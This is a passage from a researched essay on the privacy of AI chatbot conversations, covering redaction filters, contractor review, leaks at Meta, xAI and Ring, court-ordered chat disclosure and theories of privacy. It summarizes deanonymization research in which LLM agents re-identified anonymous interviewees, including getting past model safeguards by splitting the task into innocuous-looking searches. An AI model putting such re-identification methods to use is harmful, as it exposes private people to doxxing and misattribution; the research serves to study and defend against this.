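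Monitoring can also drive away the children it is meant to reach. The Vancouver counselor said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. A girl in Oklahoma said she was "too scared to be curious" after learning that her district used Gaggle, and she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period.

Students and parents have begun to challenge the practice. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*, current and former Lawrence students sued their district in 2025, accusing it of "drag-net" searches of students who were not under suspicion. Durham's school board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle because it decided the possible benefits were not worth the risk of outing students or damaging their trust in adults.

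## Removing identifying details before contractors read

The student documents that leaked in Vancouver included names, which school staff needed to help the students. Contractors who rate a chatbot's answers don't need names to judge, for example, whether a reply was condescending, so a company can remove identifying details before they read the chats. This redaction is the main protection for users whose chats go through model-improvement review.

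### How redaction works

The company first unlinks the conversation from the account by removing the username or replacing it with a random code. If it keeps a table that matches codes to accounts, it can still find the user later, for instance to honor a deletion request.

Software then searches the text for names, addresses and numbers. Older tools rely on fixed rules, such as the usual pattern of digits in a phone number. Privacy Filter, a small language model that OpenAI (2026) released for anyone to download, also uses the surrounding words. It scores each token (a word or piece of a word) against 33 labels. One label means ordinary text. The other 32 mark the beginning, middle or end of an identifier, or an identifier one token long, in each of eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The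 program then picks the highest-scoring valid sequence of labels for the whole text, so it can't mark an address as ending before it begins.

Finally, the software replaces each identifier with a placeholder. In an example email that OpenAI published with the filter, the names, phone number and file number become bracketed labels, while the news of a product launch stays readable. The filter handles only text, so it can't hide a face or a house number in an uploaded photo.

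### Why catching 98% of identifiers is not enough

Privacy Filter caught 98% of the identifying material in a large benchmark of synthetic text. It is more likely to miss something in a long conversation, which can contain many identifiers. If the filter catches each identifier with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of n is 1 − rⁿ. With 20 identifiers and a 98% catch rate, that chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

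| Share of identifiers caught | Chance that at least one of 5 survives | Chance that at least one of 20 survives | Chance that at least one of 50 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 98% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 86% | 53% | 95% | over 99.9% |

To bring the figure for 20 identifiers down to 1%, the filter would have to catch 99.95% of them.

Missed details also cluster in certain users' conversations, because a filter that doesn't recognize an unusual surname may miss it every time the user types it. As a result, fewer conversations are affected, but those users are more exposed. OpenAI warns that the filter is more likely to miss names that were rare in its training data, so people with uncommon names probably get less protection.

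The 98% is also measured by token, so an address with one word left showing still scores well. OpenAI also reports F1, which accounts for both missed identifiers and wrongly masked text. F1 was 96% when measured by token and just under 93% when the filter had to mark whole identifiers exactly.

OpenAI stress-tested how much the filter depends on nearby words by generating simple English examples in which a clue such as "my home number" came before the identifier, came after it, or was missing.

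| Kind of identifier | Caught with a clue before it | Caught with a clue after it | Caught with no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Names | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Dates | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Passwords and other secrets | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All eight categories | 86% | 71% | 58% |

These examples are deliberately hard, so they can't be used to estimate how often the filter fails in real chats. A bare string of digits can puzzle a human reader too. But people do paste addresses and numbers into chats without explaining what they are, and the filter missed most addresses even when a clue came first.

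The released filter caught 80% of the identifying text in a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions, which are closer to what users confide. Only 41% of what it masked counted as identifying, partly because the test counted only details about the person asking. Both figures rose to 96% after OpenAI trained the filter further on a tenth of the available examples.

OpenAI uses a version with further training in its own work, so its contractors may see fewer identifying details than the public scores suggest. The size of that benefit is uncertain because the improvement to 96% came from training on examples from the same collection as the test, and OpenAI's announcement includes no score for the internal version on real ChatGPT conversations.

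A company can also set the filter to mask more aggressively. It would then catch more identifiers but also remove more harmless words, some of which a reviewer may need. If a user asks how long it takes to drive from home to a hospital and the filter hides both places, the reviewer can't check the answer.

### Details that identify only in combination

A phone number or a full name can identify someone directly. A combination of common details, such as a job, a divorce and a sick parent, can also identify someone, because few people share all of them. Suppose a town of 50,000 adults has 500 teachers, one in 50 adults is getting divorced, and one in 10 has a parent with dementia. If these traits are unrelated, about ten of the teachers are getting divorced, and about one of those ten also has a parent with dementia. A colleague who read these three details could recognize that teacher at once.

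The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) cite her estimate in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* as early proof that a few ordinary facts are enough to identify someone.

Privacy Filter would leave many such facts in place even if it never made a mistake. It would mask the birth date, but it has no category for a job, an employer or an illness. OpenAI trained it to focus on personal identifiers and often to keep context only loosely tied to one person. This keeps the text useful, but the 98% score covers only the eight listed categories. A conversation with every listed identifier removed could still describe a recognizable teacher.

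### What Project Lily's contractors see

Project Lily, OpenAI's program for rating ChatGPT's replies, is an example of redaction in use. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on Cox's investigation, reports that reviewers check whether a reply answers the question and whether it is condescending, flattering, full of emojis or written in stock AI phrases. They also penalize replies in which ChatGPT claims human experience, such as working as a chef.

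OpenAI hides usernames from these reviewers and runs Privacy Filter on the text before they read it. But reviewers can still see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, shown above the prompt. Constantin says the summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. Tech Times UK reports that it also sometimes shows hobbies and personal background.

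The summary undoes part of the redaction because it gathers details that the user had scattered over months of chats, the kind that together identify people. Someone who asks only for a soup recipe may therefore reveal their job, a hobby and their home region to the person rating the recipe.

Reviewers may need the summary of a user's memories to judge a reply that draws on them, but not to check whether a reply uses too many emojis. OpenAI could show the summary only for tasks that depend on it. Project Lily's reviewers also don't grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, so many of them could probably work with heavier masking than a fact-checker could.

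OpenAI acknowledged that the filter is more likely to let sensitive details through in shorter sessions. The stress tests suggest that this is because a short exchange contains fewer clues about what a number or a name refers to. Long conversations provide more clues, but they also contain more identifiers to miss, and the filter handles references between distant messages badly. For example, if a user announces a code word for an account number and gives the number later, the filter is less likely to catch the number the further apart the two are.

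Users often ask ChatGPT to keep a secret, according to Tech Times UK. Redaction can hide who made the request, but the contractor still reads the secret.

Hiding the username can also make it harder to help a user at risk. Project Lily operates separately from the teams that look for threats and self-harm. A contractor who finds a suicidal message can't tell those teams who sent it unless OpenAI can trace the conversation back to the account, and it is unclear whether it can.

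Anthropic detaches chats from accounts before this kind of review, as Google does for outside reviewers. This stops a reviewer from looking up the user, but it doesn't remove a name the user typed into the conversation.

### How well language models can identify people

Working out who wrote an anonymous text used to take a skilled person hours. In 2026 several research teams showed that a language model with web search can often do it in minutes, for a few dollars or less.

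Much of this research uses interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, in which 1,250 professionals told an AI interviewer how they use AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 scientists who had mentioned published work and had a model search for the publications. Li confirmed six matches, some of them to theses, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some scientists revealed little at first, but the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details that together identified the project. Chatbots also ask follow-up questions, so their users may gradually reveal themselves too.

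The models' safeguards didn't prevent this, because Li divided the work into searches that looked harmless. When Li told Anthropic about the matches, the company answered that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." That defense is reasonable for people who agreed to publication, but it wouldn't work for ordinary chat users, who have not agreed to publish anything and depend on redaction when contractors read their conversations.

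Lermen and colleagues tested a larger group, 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to identify each person. It named the right person for 226 of them (67%) and the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers acknowledge that people who link an account to their real name are probably easier to find than most.

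Researchers who study real anonymous text can't always check whether a guess about the writer's identity is correct. Wen and Li (2026) avoided this problem in *AgentDoxx* by generating 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best model set-ups correctly named 47% to 48% of these people. Many guesses were wrong, but the models also rated their confidence. For the six set-ups with the most reliable ratings, 89% to 97% of the high-confidence answers were correct. An attacker could therefore keep only the high-confidence answers, most of which would be correct.

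Blocking web search would not have prevented every identification. Without search, three models still identified between 15% and 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

Wen and Li then tested name masking, the kind of redaction many public chat datasets use. They masked names, places and other standard identifiers in 143 interviews where at least one model had already identified the person. At least one of 12 model set-ups still identified the person in 85% of them. The average set-up's success rate fell only from 75% to 62%, because most of the useful clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a number of years.

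The researchers chose people with a public presence, then chose interviews whose subjects models could already identify, so the 85% figure doesn't measure the risk for an average ChatGPT user. When they examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found 43 convincing matches, or 3.4%. That rate is probably a better guide to the risk for people who have published little about themselves, although it excludes any matches the researchers missed. A long chat history, or a memory summary drawn from one, may also reveal more than a single interview about work.

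Few contractors are likely to try to identify someone this way, because they would have to copy the conversation into another service and break a confidentiality agreement. The experiments matter more if a batch of redacted chats leaks, because anyone who obtained it could cheaply search for thousands of people.

Mistakes can also harm people who never used the chatbot. In some of Wen and Li's tests, the right name appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer. In 82% of those cases, it named a specific wrong person. An attacker could therefore attribute a user's disclosure about addiction or abuse to someone who had nothing to do with it.

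### Stronger redaction and what it removes

Software can do better if it looks for whatever might identify this particular person, instead of checking a fixed list. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built a system that works in three stages:

1. A model with web search lists the details that could reveal the speaker, such as an unusual project.
2. A model repeatedly rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those details, and the software masks every passage that changed.
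3. A model writes several sets of replacements for the masked passages. The software picks the version that reveals least, and uses the amount of useful content as a tie-breaker.

The researchers tested the new system on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews whose speakers they had already identified. After standard masking, AI agents could still identify 26 to 40 of the speakers, depending on the agent. After the new system rewrote the interviews, the agents identified zero to seven. The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the combinations of facts that the researchers wanted to preserve for analysis.

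For Project Lily, the lost detail might matter little. A reviewer can check for flattery just as well if "a midwife in Dundee" becomes "a health worker in Scotland." But the software would also have to change ChatGPT's reply to match, so the reviewer would be rating a slightly altered version of it. The first stage also creates a privacy risk, because a model must try to work out who the user is and may send revealing search queries to another company.

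Wen and Li replaced true details with plausible false ones. This cut the average success rate from 75% to 34%, but it stopped every set-up in only 44 of the 143 interviews. Some reasoning models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors.

Instructing the models not to identify anyone reduced the average further, to 22%. This helps when the company running the model controls its instructions, but does little against an attacker who can choose the model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download, performed no worse with the instruction than without it. Some models withheld a name but still described the person's job and institution closely enough for a reader to find them.

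### Default settings and notice

Since redaction leaves some risk, it matters whether users know that people may read their chats and whether they have agreed to it. OpenAI's opt-out rule includes everyone who has never opened the settings menu, many of whom have made no decision about human review. Anthropic told Cox that its human review covers users who have turned on the relevant setting.

The companies also differ in how prominently they mention human readers. Gemini displays a line saying that people review some saved chats. OpenAI's policy states that a limited number of authorized staff and trusted service providers may access content to improve its models. A careful reader could infer that contractors read chats, but someone who thinks of a "service provider" as a company that runs servers might not.

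Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their conversations. The company did not answer before publication, but later pointed to a help page. A help page mostly reaches people who already suspect something and go looking. The evidence that ChatGPT users don't know is thin, though, because Cox's source was guessing at what users imagine. A better test would be to ask a random sample of them whether a person might read what they type.

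### What European law requires

A September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes it difficult for OpenAI to argue that it needn't tell users about contractors who can't identify them. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's data protection supervisor challenged the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The agency had asked shareholders and creditors for comments and passed some of the comments to a consulting firm with codes in place of names.

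The court held that the duty to inform people applies when an organization collects their data, before it transfers any. It also held that the duty depends on what the collecting organization knows, not on whether the recipient can identify anyone. Constantin concludes that OpenAI therefore owed users this information when it collected their conversations, regardless of whether a contractor could later identify them.

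The reasoning fits Project Lily well. OpenAI knows which account a conversation came from when it collects it, and removing the username later doesn't change that. But the case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs companies, so a court would have to apply its matching provisions. The ruling also leaves open how plain the notice must be. OpenAI could argue that the phrase "trusted service providers" is enough, while a regulator could answer that users need to know that people will read their messages.

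Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis, Constantin reports. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign on Italian television and radio. Courts can annul such fines, and even one that survived a challenge wouldn't settle whether OpenAI has told users enough about Project Lily, which became public later. The campaign is still a notable remedy because broadcast advertisements can reach people who never read a privacy policy.

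### The dispute over consent in American courts

Two days after Cox's article appeared, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that the company misled them about privacy because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

OpenAI may respond as it did to an earlier lawsuit about data sharing. In August 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss that claim, arguing that the plaintiff had agreed to its terms of use and privacy policy, which it said expressly tell users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)).

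Accepting terms that mention "third parties" may contractually bind users, since people routinely agree to terms they haven't read. It is much weaker evidence that they understood what would happen. "Third parties" could mean a payment processor, a hosting company or a person reading about someone's divorce, and many users would object only to the last.

A short notice beside the text box, with a link to the setting, would make consent more meaningful. It might also lead some users to opt out or confide less, which would leave OpenAI with fewer real conversations to use in improving its replies. Even a clear notice would not reach the people users describe, such as a spouse or parent.

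## Leaks and misuse of reviewed or retained conversations

Once a company has stored a conversation, reviewers may tell others what they read, employees may look up people they know, and a court may order the company to hand it over. The best-documented cases at AI companies come from reviews done to improve models.

### Meta's chatbot contractors

In 2025, four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot told Business Insider that users had shared their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that some had sent selfies or explicit photos (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Some users wrote to the chatbot as if to a friend or romantic partner. The contractors worked through Outlier and Alignerr, two platforms that recruit people to train AI.

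Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* reports that Meta had placed some of this personal data alongside the chats, so not all of it came from users' messages. Redacting the text of a chat does not remove details the company adds back, and Project Lily's memory summaries have the same problem.

Meta told Smith that it deliberately limits the personal information contractors see, but that those working on AI personalization may see some of it. Some of the exposure was therefore company policy rather than a redaction failure. The contractors also said that unredacted personal data was more common in their Meta projects than in similar work for other Silicon Valley clients. If so, Meta could probably have removed more, though the four contractors may not have seen a typical mix of projects. In its statement, Meta promised to act against anyone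 who misused the data but announced no change to what contractors could see.

### Sexual conversations at xAI

At xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, some reviewers were the company's own employees. Business Insider found that some of them had encountered AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Of the 30 current and former workers it interviewed, 12 had come across sexually explicit material, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’*. Some workers transcribed users' explicit conversations. Workers felt they were eavesdropping on people who "clearly didn't understand" that anyone was listening, as Tangermann reports in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*.

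Some of the audio came from cars. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that a manager described hearing lewd conversations between Tesla occupants and the car's chatbot. A passenger in one of those cars might never have agreed to xAI's terms.

xAI had once told several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. That rule also kept reviewers out of many intimate chats, even though privacy was not its stated purpose. By summer 2025 the company had relaxed it. xAI also asked employees to sign a waiver accepting that they would see disturbing content. The waiver may have prepared them for the work, but it did nothing to tell users that someone would hear them.

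Regulators in California, Britain and the EU later investigated the sexualized images Grok made of real people, but those inquiries didn't directly address who had listened to Grok's users.

The workers' accounts also show a benefit of human review, since the workers came across material that American law requires companies to report. Tangermann notes that xAI filed no reports with NCMEC for 2024. That doesn't prove xAI broke the law, because the workers' accounts don't establish what it knew that year.

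### Footage from Meta's glasses

In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten described what workers in Nairobi saw in footage from Meta's AI glasses. The workers, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, labeled objects in videos to train Meta's AI and checked transcripts to see whether it had answered questions properly.

Workers reviewing footage from Meta's AI glasses saw people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. In one case, a man's glasses kept recording in a bedroom where a woman, apparently his wife, later undressed, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Workers also saw bank details, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*.

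Meta says it filters the footage, including by blurring faces, before reviewers see it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that workers said the blurring often failed. Even perfect face blurring would leave naked bodies visible, and a visible bank card could still identify its owner.

Accounts conflict on whether users consented. Meta told the BBC that it gets "clear user consent" for human review, and Fortune (2026) described the footage as coming from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. But the privacy group NOYB argues that users often don't realize the camera is recording when they talk to the assistant. One Sama worker thought the people in the videos couldn't have known, or they wouldn't have been recording. Even if users did consent, the man who left his glasses in the bedroom couldn't consent for the woman the glasses filmed.

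Meta paused its work with Sama and then ended the contract less than two months after the Swedish investigation. Sama said 1,108 workers would lose their jobs as a result. Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards, but Sama said Meta had never told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement believes that Meta wanted to stop workers from speaking out, and that the standards were "standards of secrecy." Meta has not addressed that allegation. In November, Sama told creditors that it was liquidating and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

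Britain's data protection regulator wrote to Meta to ask how it was complying with the law. Kenya's regulator opened an investigation on its own initiative, which it confirmed on March 31, according to HapaKenya (2026).

American customers sued Meta in March, alleging that it had sold the glasses as "designed for privacy" while sending recordings to contractors. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports that they widened the case on August 31 to include bystanders. The plaintiffs now argue that even a bystander who agrees to be filmed hasn't agreed to let people overseas inspect the recording. Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

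### Voice assistants in 2019

Companies had faced similar complaints years earlier. In 2019 the Guardian reported that Apple contractors regularly heard sensitive recordings from its voice assistant, Siri, and that the company had "no specific procedures" for handling them. Bloomberg found that thousands of employees and contractors around the world transcribed and reviewed clips from Amazon's Alexa. Smith notes that Microsoft's contractors often heard children whose Xbox consoles had started recording by accident.

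An accidental recording differs from a leaked chat because the person speaking hasn't chosen to tell a machine anything, so a warning beside a text box wouldn't help. The same problem can arise with any AI device that listens or films, as it did with Meta's glasses.

Facebook paid contractors to transcribe users' audio chats without telling the contractors where the recordings came from. The company said those users had opted into transcription, but it paused the practice.

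In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $30.8 million to settle two sets of American claims, according to NTD. Of that, $5.8 million was for claims about its camera company, Ring. The other $25 million was for claims that Amazon illegally kept children's Alexa recordings, which concerned how long it kept them rather than who listened to them.

### Employees who looked without permission

Reviewers at Meta and xAI saw private material because their jobs required it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that any employee or contractor at Ring could view customers' private videos, even when their job didn't require it. Over several months in 2017, one man watched thousands of recordings from women's cameras, some of them in bedrooms and bathrooms.

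A male Ring employee watched videos of women on hundreds of occasions, often for an hour or more a day. Ring's systems didn't catch him. A supervisor became suspicious after noticing that he watched only videos of "pretty girls," according to the FTC complaint quoted by Good Morning America. Ring fired him, but the FTC alleged that another male employee watched a female colleague's stored videos without permission in 2018.

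Ring then restricted access, but it couldn't determine how many other employees had watched customers inappropriately, because it hadn't recorded who viewed what.

The settlement required Ring to pay $5.8 million, adopt safeguards for human review, and delete customer videos it had obtained before 2018, along with any models and algorithms it had derived from them. The FTC later sent customers 117,044 payments totaling more than $5.6 million. Ring (2023) denied breaking the law and said it had addressed the problems well before the FTC's inquiry began. Because the company settled, the allegations never went to trial.

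The FTC also alleged that weak security let hackers into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. Some hackers watched stored videos, while others used the cameras' speakers to threaten families. Reviewers played no part in those break-ins, but the same risk applies to retained conversations, since someone who steals a user's password can gain access to anything the company keeps for that user, including years of chats.

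In 2010, Google fired a 27-year-old engineer who had looked into the accounts of four minors he met through a computer club in Seattle. His job keeping Google's services running gave him wide access to users' accounts. He used what he found to harass the teenagers, and Google acted after they and their parents complained, according to The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails*. The company confirmed that it had previously fired another employee for a similar breach, and promised to monitor staff more closely.

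A Google engineer read teenagers' messages despite what the company's statement called "strict internal privacy policies" against doing so (quoted in *Google fires engineer for violating privacy policies*, 2010). He might have escaped notice for longer if he hadn't revealed that he knew what the messages said.

### Chat logs that courts order companies to hand over

In the largest disclosure of ChatGPT conversations, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of them. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company for using their articles to train its models, and they wanted the chat logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work. The Times first sought 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

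OpenAI drew these logs at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, leaving out business, education and developer accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample also excluded temporary and deleted chats.

OpenAI had proposed searching for chats that involved the publishers' work instead of producing the whole sample. The magistrate judge refused, and in January 2026 the district judge upheld her decision, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The magistrate judge reasoned that unrelated chats could bear on OpenAI's claim of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. An expert estimating how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, for example, also needs the chats in which it doesn't,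 so the evidence came to include chats from people who had never asked about a newspaper.

According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), the court relied on three safeguards: it had reduced the number of chats from tens of billions to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would restrict how the parties used the material. OpenAI says it also set up access controls to prevent the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

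These safeguards are stronger than a contractor's confidentiality agreement, because a court can punish anyone who breaks its order. However, Anderson Kill considers the quality of the redaction unclear. If one conversation in 1,000 still identified its author after redaction, the sample would contain 20,000 such conversations.

Other companies and batches of logs are also involved in copyright litigation:

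| Company | Conversations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 million | OpenAI complied with the order to produce them |
| OpenAI | 88 million | The magistrate judge ordered their production in March 2026 |
| Microsoft | 8.1 million | Microsoft agreed to share these Copilot logs |
| Anthropic | 5 million | Anthropic was willing to produce them in another case, according to OpenAI |

The 88 million conversations date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as "recently discovered," and the parties planned to discuss privacy protections in a confidential meeting. If OpenAI itself found them late in the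 case, it may not have had a full inventory of its stored chats.

### How retention leads to disclosure

A court can only make a company hand over conversations that still exist. Users who had deleted their chats were not included in the sample of 20 million conversations, so deletion protected them.

A lawsuit can end that protection. According to The Decoder, a court order in June 2025 required OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, after publishers accused it of destroying evidence through automatic deletion. OpenAI warned that keeping logs longer would increase the risk of a data breach. It fought the requirement and says it has since restored users' control over their chats.

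A company's ordinary retention period still matters because it determines how many chats exist when a court order arrives. Anthropic keeps chats for up to 30 days if the user declines training, so a court could demand about one month of that user's past chats. It keeps flagged chats for up to two years, so a court could demand those for much longer, including any that a classifier flagged by mistake.

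Companies that delete or redact chats to protect users may also be accused of hiding evidence. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for this (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). They allege that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations, making them unsearchable, and redacted the 20 million so heavily that they became "unusable" (The New York Times, 2026, *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026*). These are one side's allegations, but they show that users may want more redaction than an opposing lawyer will accept.

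In September 2026 the parties asked the district judge to decide the fair use question without a trial. On November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, and he had not ruled when Hendrix (2026) described the case in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Even if OpenAI wins, the ruling will come too late to keep the 20 million chats from the publishers' side.

### Whether safety review carries the same risk

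None of these reviewer or insider cases involved chats that an AI company had flagged for safety review. The closest parallel is the Vancouver school district's accidental release of student documents that Gaggle's software had flagged for safety review. Courts can also make safety cases public. The Tumbler Ridge chats due for release on December 8 belong to a user whose first account OpenAI's safety staff had reviewed and banned.

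Model-improvement review probably carries a higher risk of a leak because it involves more readers. If each reader independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking material in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 500 readers and 2% with 20. These numbers are illustrative, and real risks also depend on pay, supervision and how many conversations each reader can open.

A leak from safety review could do more damage than one from a rating task, which may show a contractor a stranger's selfie, because a safety file may connect a named account to suicidal thoughts or a suspected crime. The Ring and Google cases are more relevant here than those involving contractors, since the employees could connect what they saw to particular people. They also show that keeping the team small isn't enough protection, because one person with broad access can harm many users.

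A lack of reported leaks from safety review would be weak evidence that none had happened. Workers exposed the practices at Meta and xAI by talking to journalists. The man at Ring was caught because a supervisor became suspicious, and the engineer at Google because his victims complained. If a safety reviewer misuses a flagged chat, the user may never learn that anyone opened it, and so may have no chance to complain. A reviewer who wants to warn the public risks breaking a confidentiality agreement, and in a small team the employer could easily guess who spoke. The job losses at Sama may also discourage others from speaking, whatever Meta's reason for ending the contract.

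Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has misused a company's flagged chats, and a 20% chance that the public would hear about such misuse. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate only to 44%, which is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5). If the chance of the public hearing about it were 90%, the estimate should fall to 9%. A lack of reports would be stronger evidence against misuse if companies published the results of outside audits of their access logs.

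## Whether reading by a machine costs less privacy

Software can't gossip about a user's divorce or look up a former partner out of curiosity. Most proposals for reducing human review therefore have software do more of the reading, on the assumption that this costs users less privacy. The argument runs as follows:

1. A user loses privacy only when another person gains access to information about them.
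2. Software is not a person.
3. Scanning by software therefore takes no privacy from the user.
4. When software does work that reviewers would otherwise do, fewer people gain access to users' conversations.
5. So replacing reviewers with software protects privacy.

Most of the dispute concerns steps 1 and 4.

### Why only human readers might count

In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, Posner (2005), an American appeals judge, defended the US government's electronic surveillance of its citizens. He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy," because a computer is not a sentient being, and that sifting by computer keeps intelligence officers from reading most private data. In a follow-up quoted by Young (2006), he placed the legal limit at the point where an officer wants to examine a conversation the program has picked out. Human review at a chatbot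 company begins at the same point, when software has flagged a conversation for a person to read.

Calo (2011) notes in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* that Posner also thought professionalism could limit the harm when people read private material, as it does when a doctor examines a patient. If trained reviewers do little harm for this reason, Posner's view gives companies less reason to replace them with software than it first seems.

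Tokson, in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, also holds that people lose no privacy when only automated systems handle their information, but he uses this to argue for more legal protection. Under the third-party doctrine, Americans give up their Fourth Amendment interest in information they voluntarily disclose to someone else. Tokson objects that courts have begun to apply this doctrine to information disclosed to automated systems. By his reasoning, if only a machine has processed a person's messages, the person hasn't disclosed them to anyone and should keep Fourth Amendment protection. That argument would be harder to make for a chatbot whose terms allow people to read the chats.

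### Software also reads what nobody would have read

Step 4 assumes that software takes over reading that people would otherwise do. But *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* describes how AI allows surveillance on a scale that was once impractical. Listening to phone calls used to require one listener per call. OpenAI could never hire enough people to read every user's chats, so without software most chats would go unread.

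Monitoring software exposes far fewer people to human reading than having staff search for threats at random would. It still exposes more people than no monitoring would, because each false positive can lead a reviewer to a chat that nobody would otherwise have opened.

American courts disagree about how to measure the size of such a scan. Kerr's *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) asks whether the size depends on the database, the filter's setting or what the filter returns. In the earlier worked example, the database holds 100 million conversations and the filter returns about 101,000 of them.

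Some people compare scanning to a police dog's sniff, as a reader did in response to Chopra (2014), in *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?* The US Supreme Court has held that having a dog sniff a container for drugs isn't a search, because the dog alerts only to something illegal and officers don't see the contents before it alerts. Text classifiers are less selective. Anthropic's classifiers have flagged CVs and fantasy games, and a reviewer who opens such a chat sees only lawful material.

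Chopra himself wants the law to treat programs as agents of whoever deploys them. This would weaken step 2, since a company presumably couldn't disclaim what its own agent had read.

### Accounts of privacy that need no human reader

Calo distinguishes two kinds of privacy harm. Subjective harm is the perception of unwanted observation, such as the anxiety of believing that someone is watching. Objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against them. Neither requires a human reader, since someone can feel watched by an empty camera housing, and a program can deny someone a benefit without any official seeing the file.

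Calo also suggests judging subjective harm by how much observation people perceive and how strongly they dislike it. This helps explain why human and machine reading are hard to compare. Most users would probably mind a classifier less than a stranger, but the classifier reads everything they write.

However, he questions whether even a hidden Peeping Tom causes privacy harm if the victim never finds out. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who secretly reads a confession and does nothing with it might cause no privacy harm, while a scanner the user knows about could. Many people would still regard the secret reading as a loss of privacy.

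Other theorists define privacy as control. Alan Westin, whom Calo quotes, defined it as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. A user who can't opt out of scanning lacks some of that control even if no person reads the results. But not every control theorist would agree that this is a loss of privacy. Richard Parker defined privacy as control over who can sense us, and considered data collection only a threat to it.

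Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, asks whether information is gathered and shared according to the norms of the setting. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, divides these norms into those about what is appropriate to reveal and those about where the information may go. Patients are expected to tell a doctor about their illnesses but not their salaries. In an example from *Privacy* in *Bit by Bit*, many patients would accept their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but not selling them to a marketing company.

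The theory of contextual integrity describes each flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent or confidentiality. A change in any of these creates a new flow that needs its own justification. Replacing a human reviewer with software changes the recipient. Using a chat to detect threats instead of to answer the user is also a change, whether a person or software reads it.

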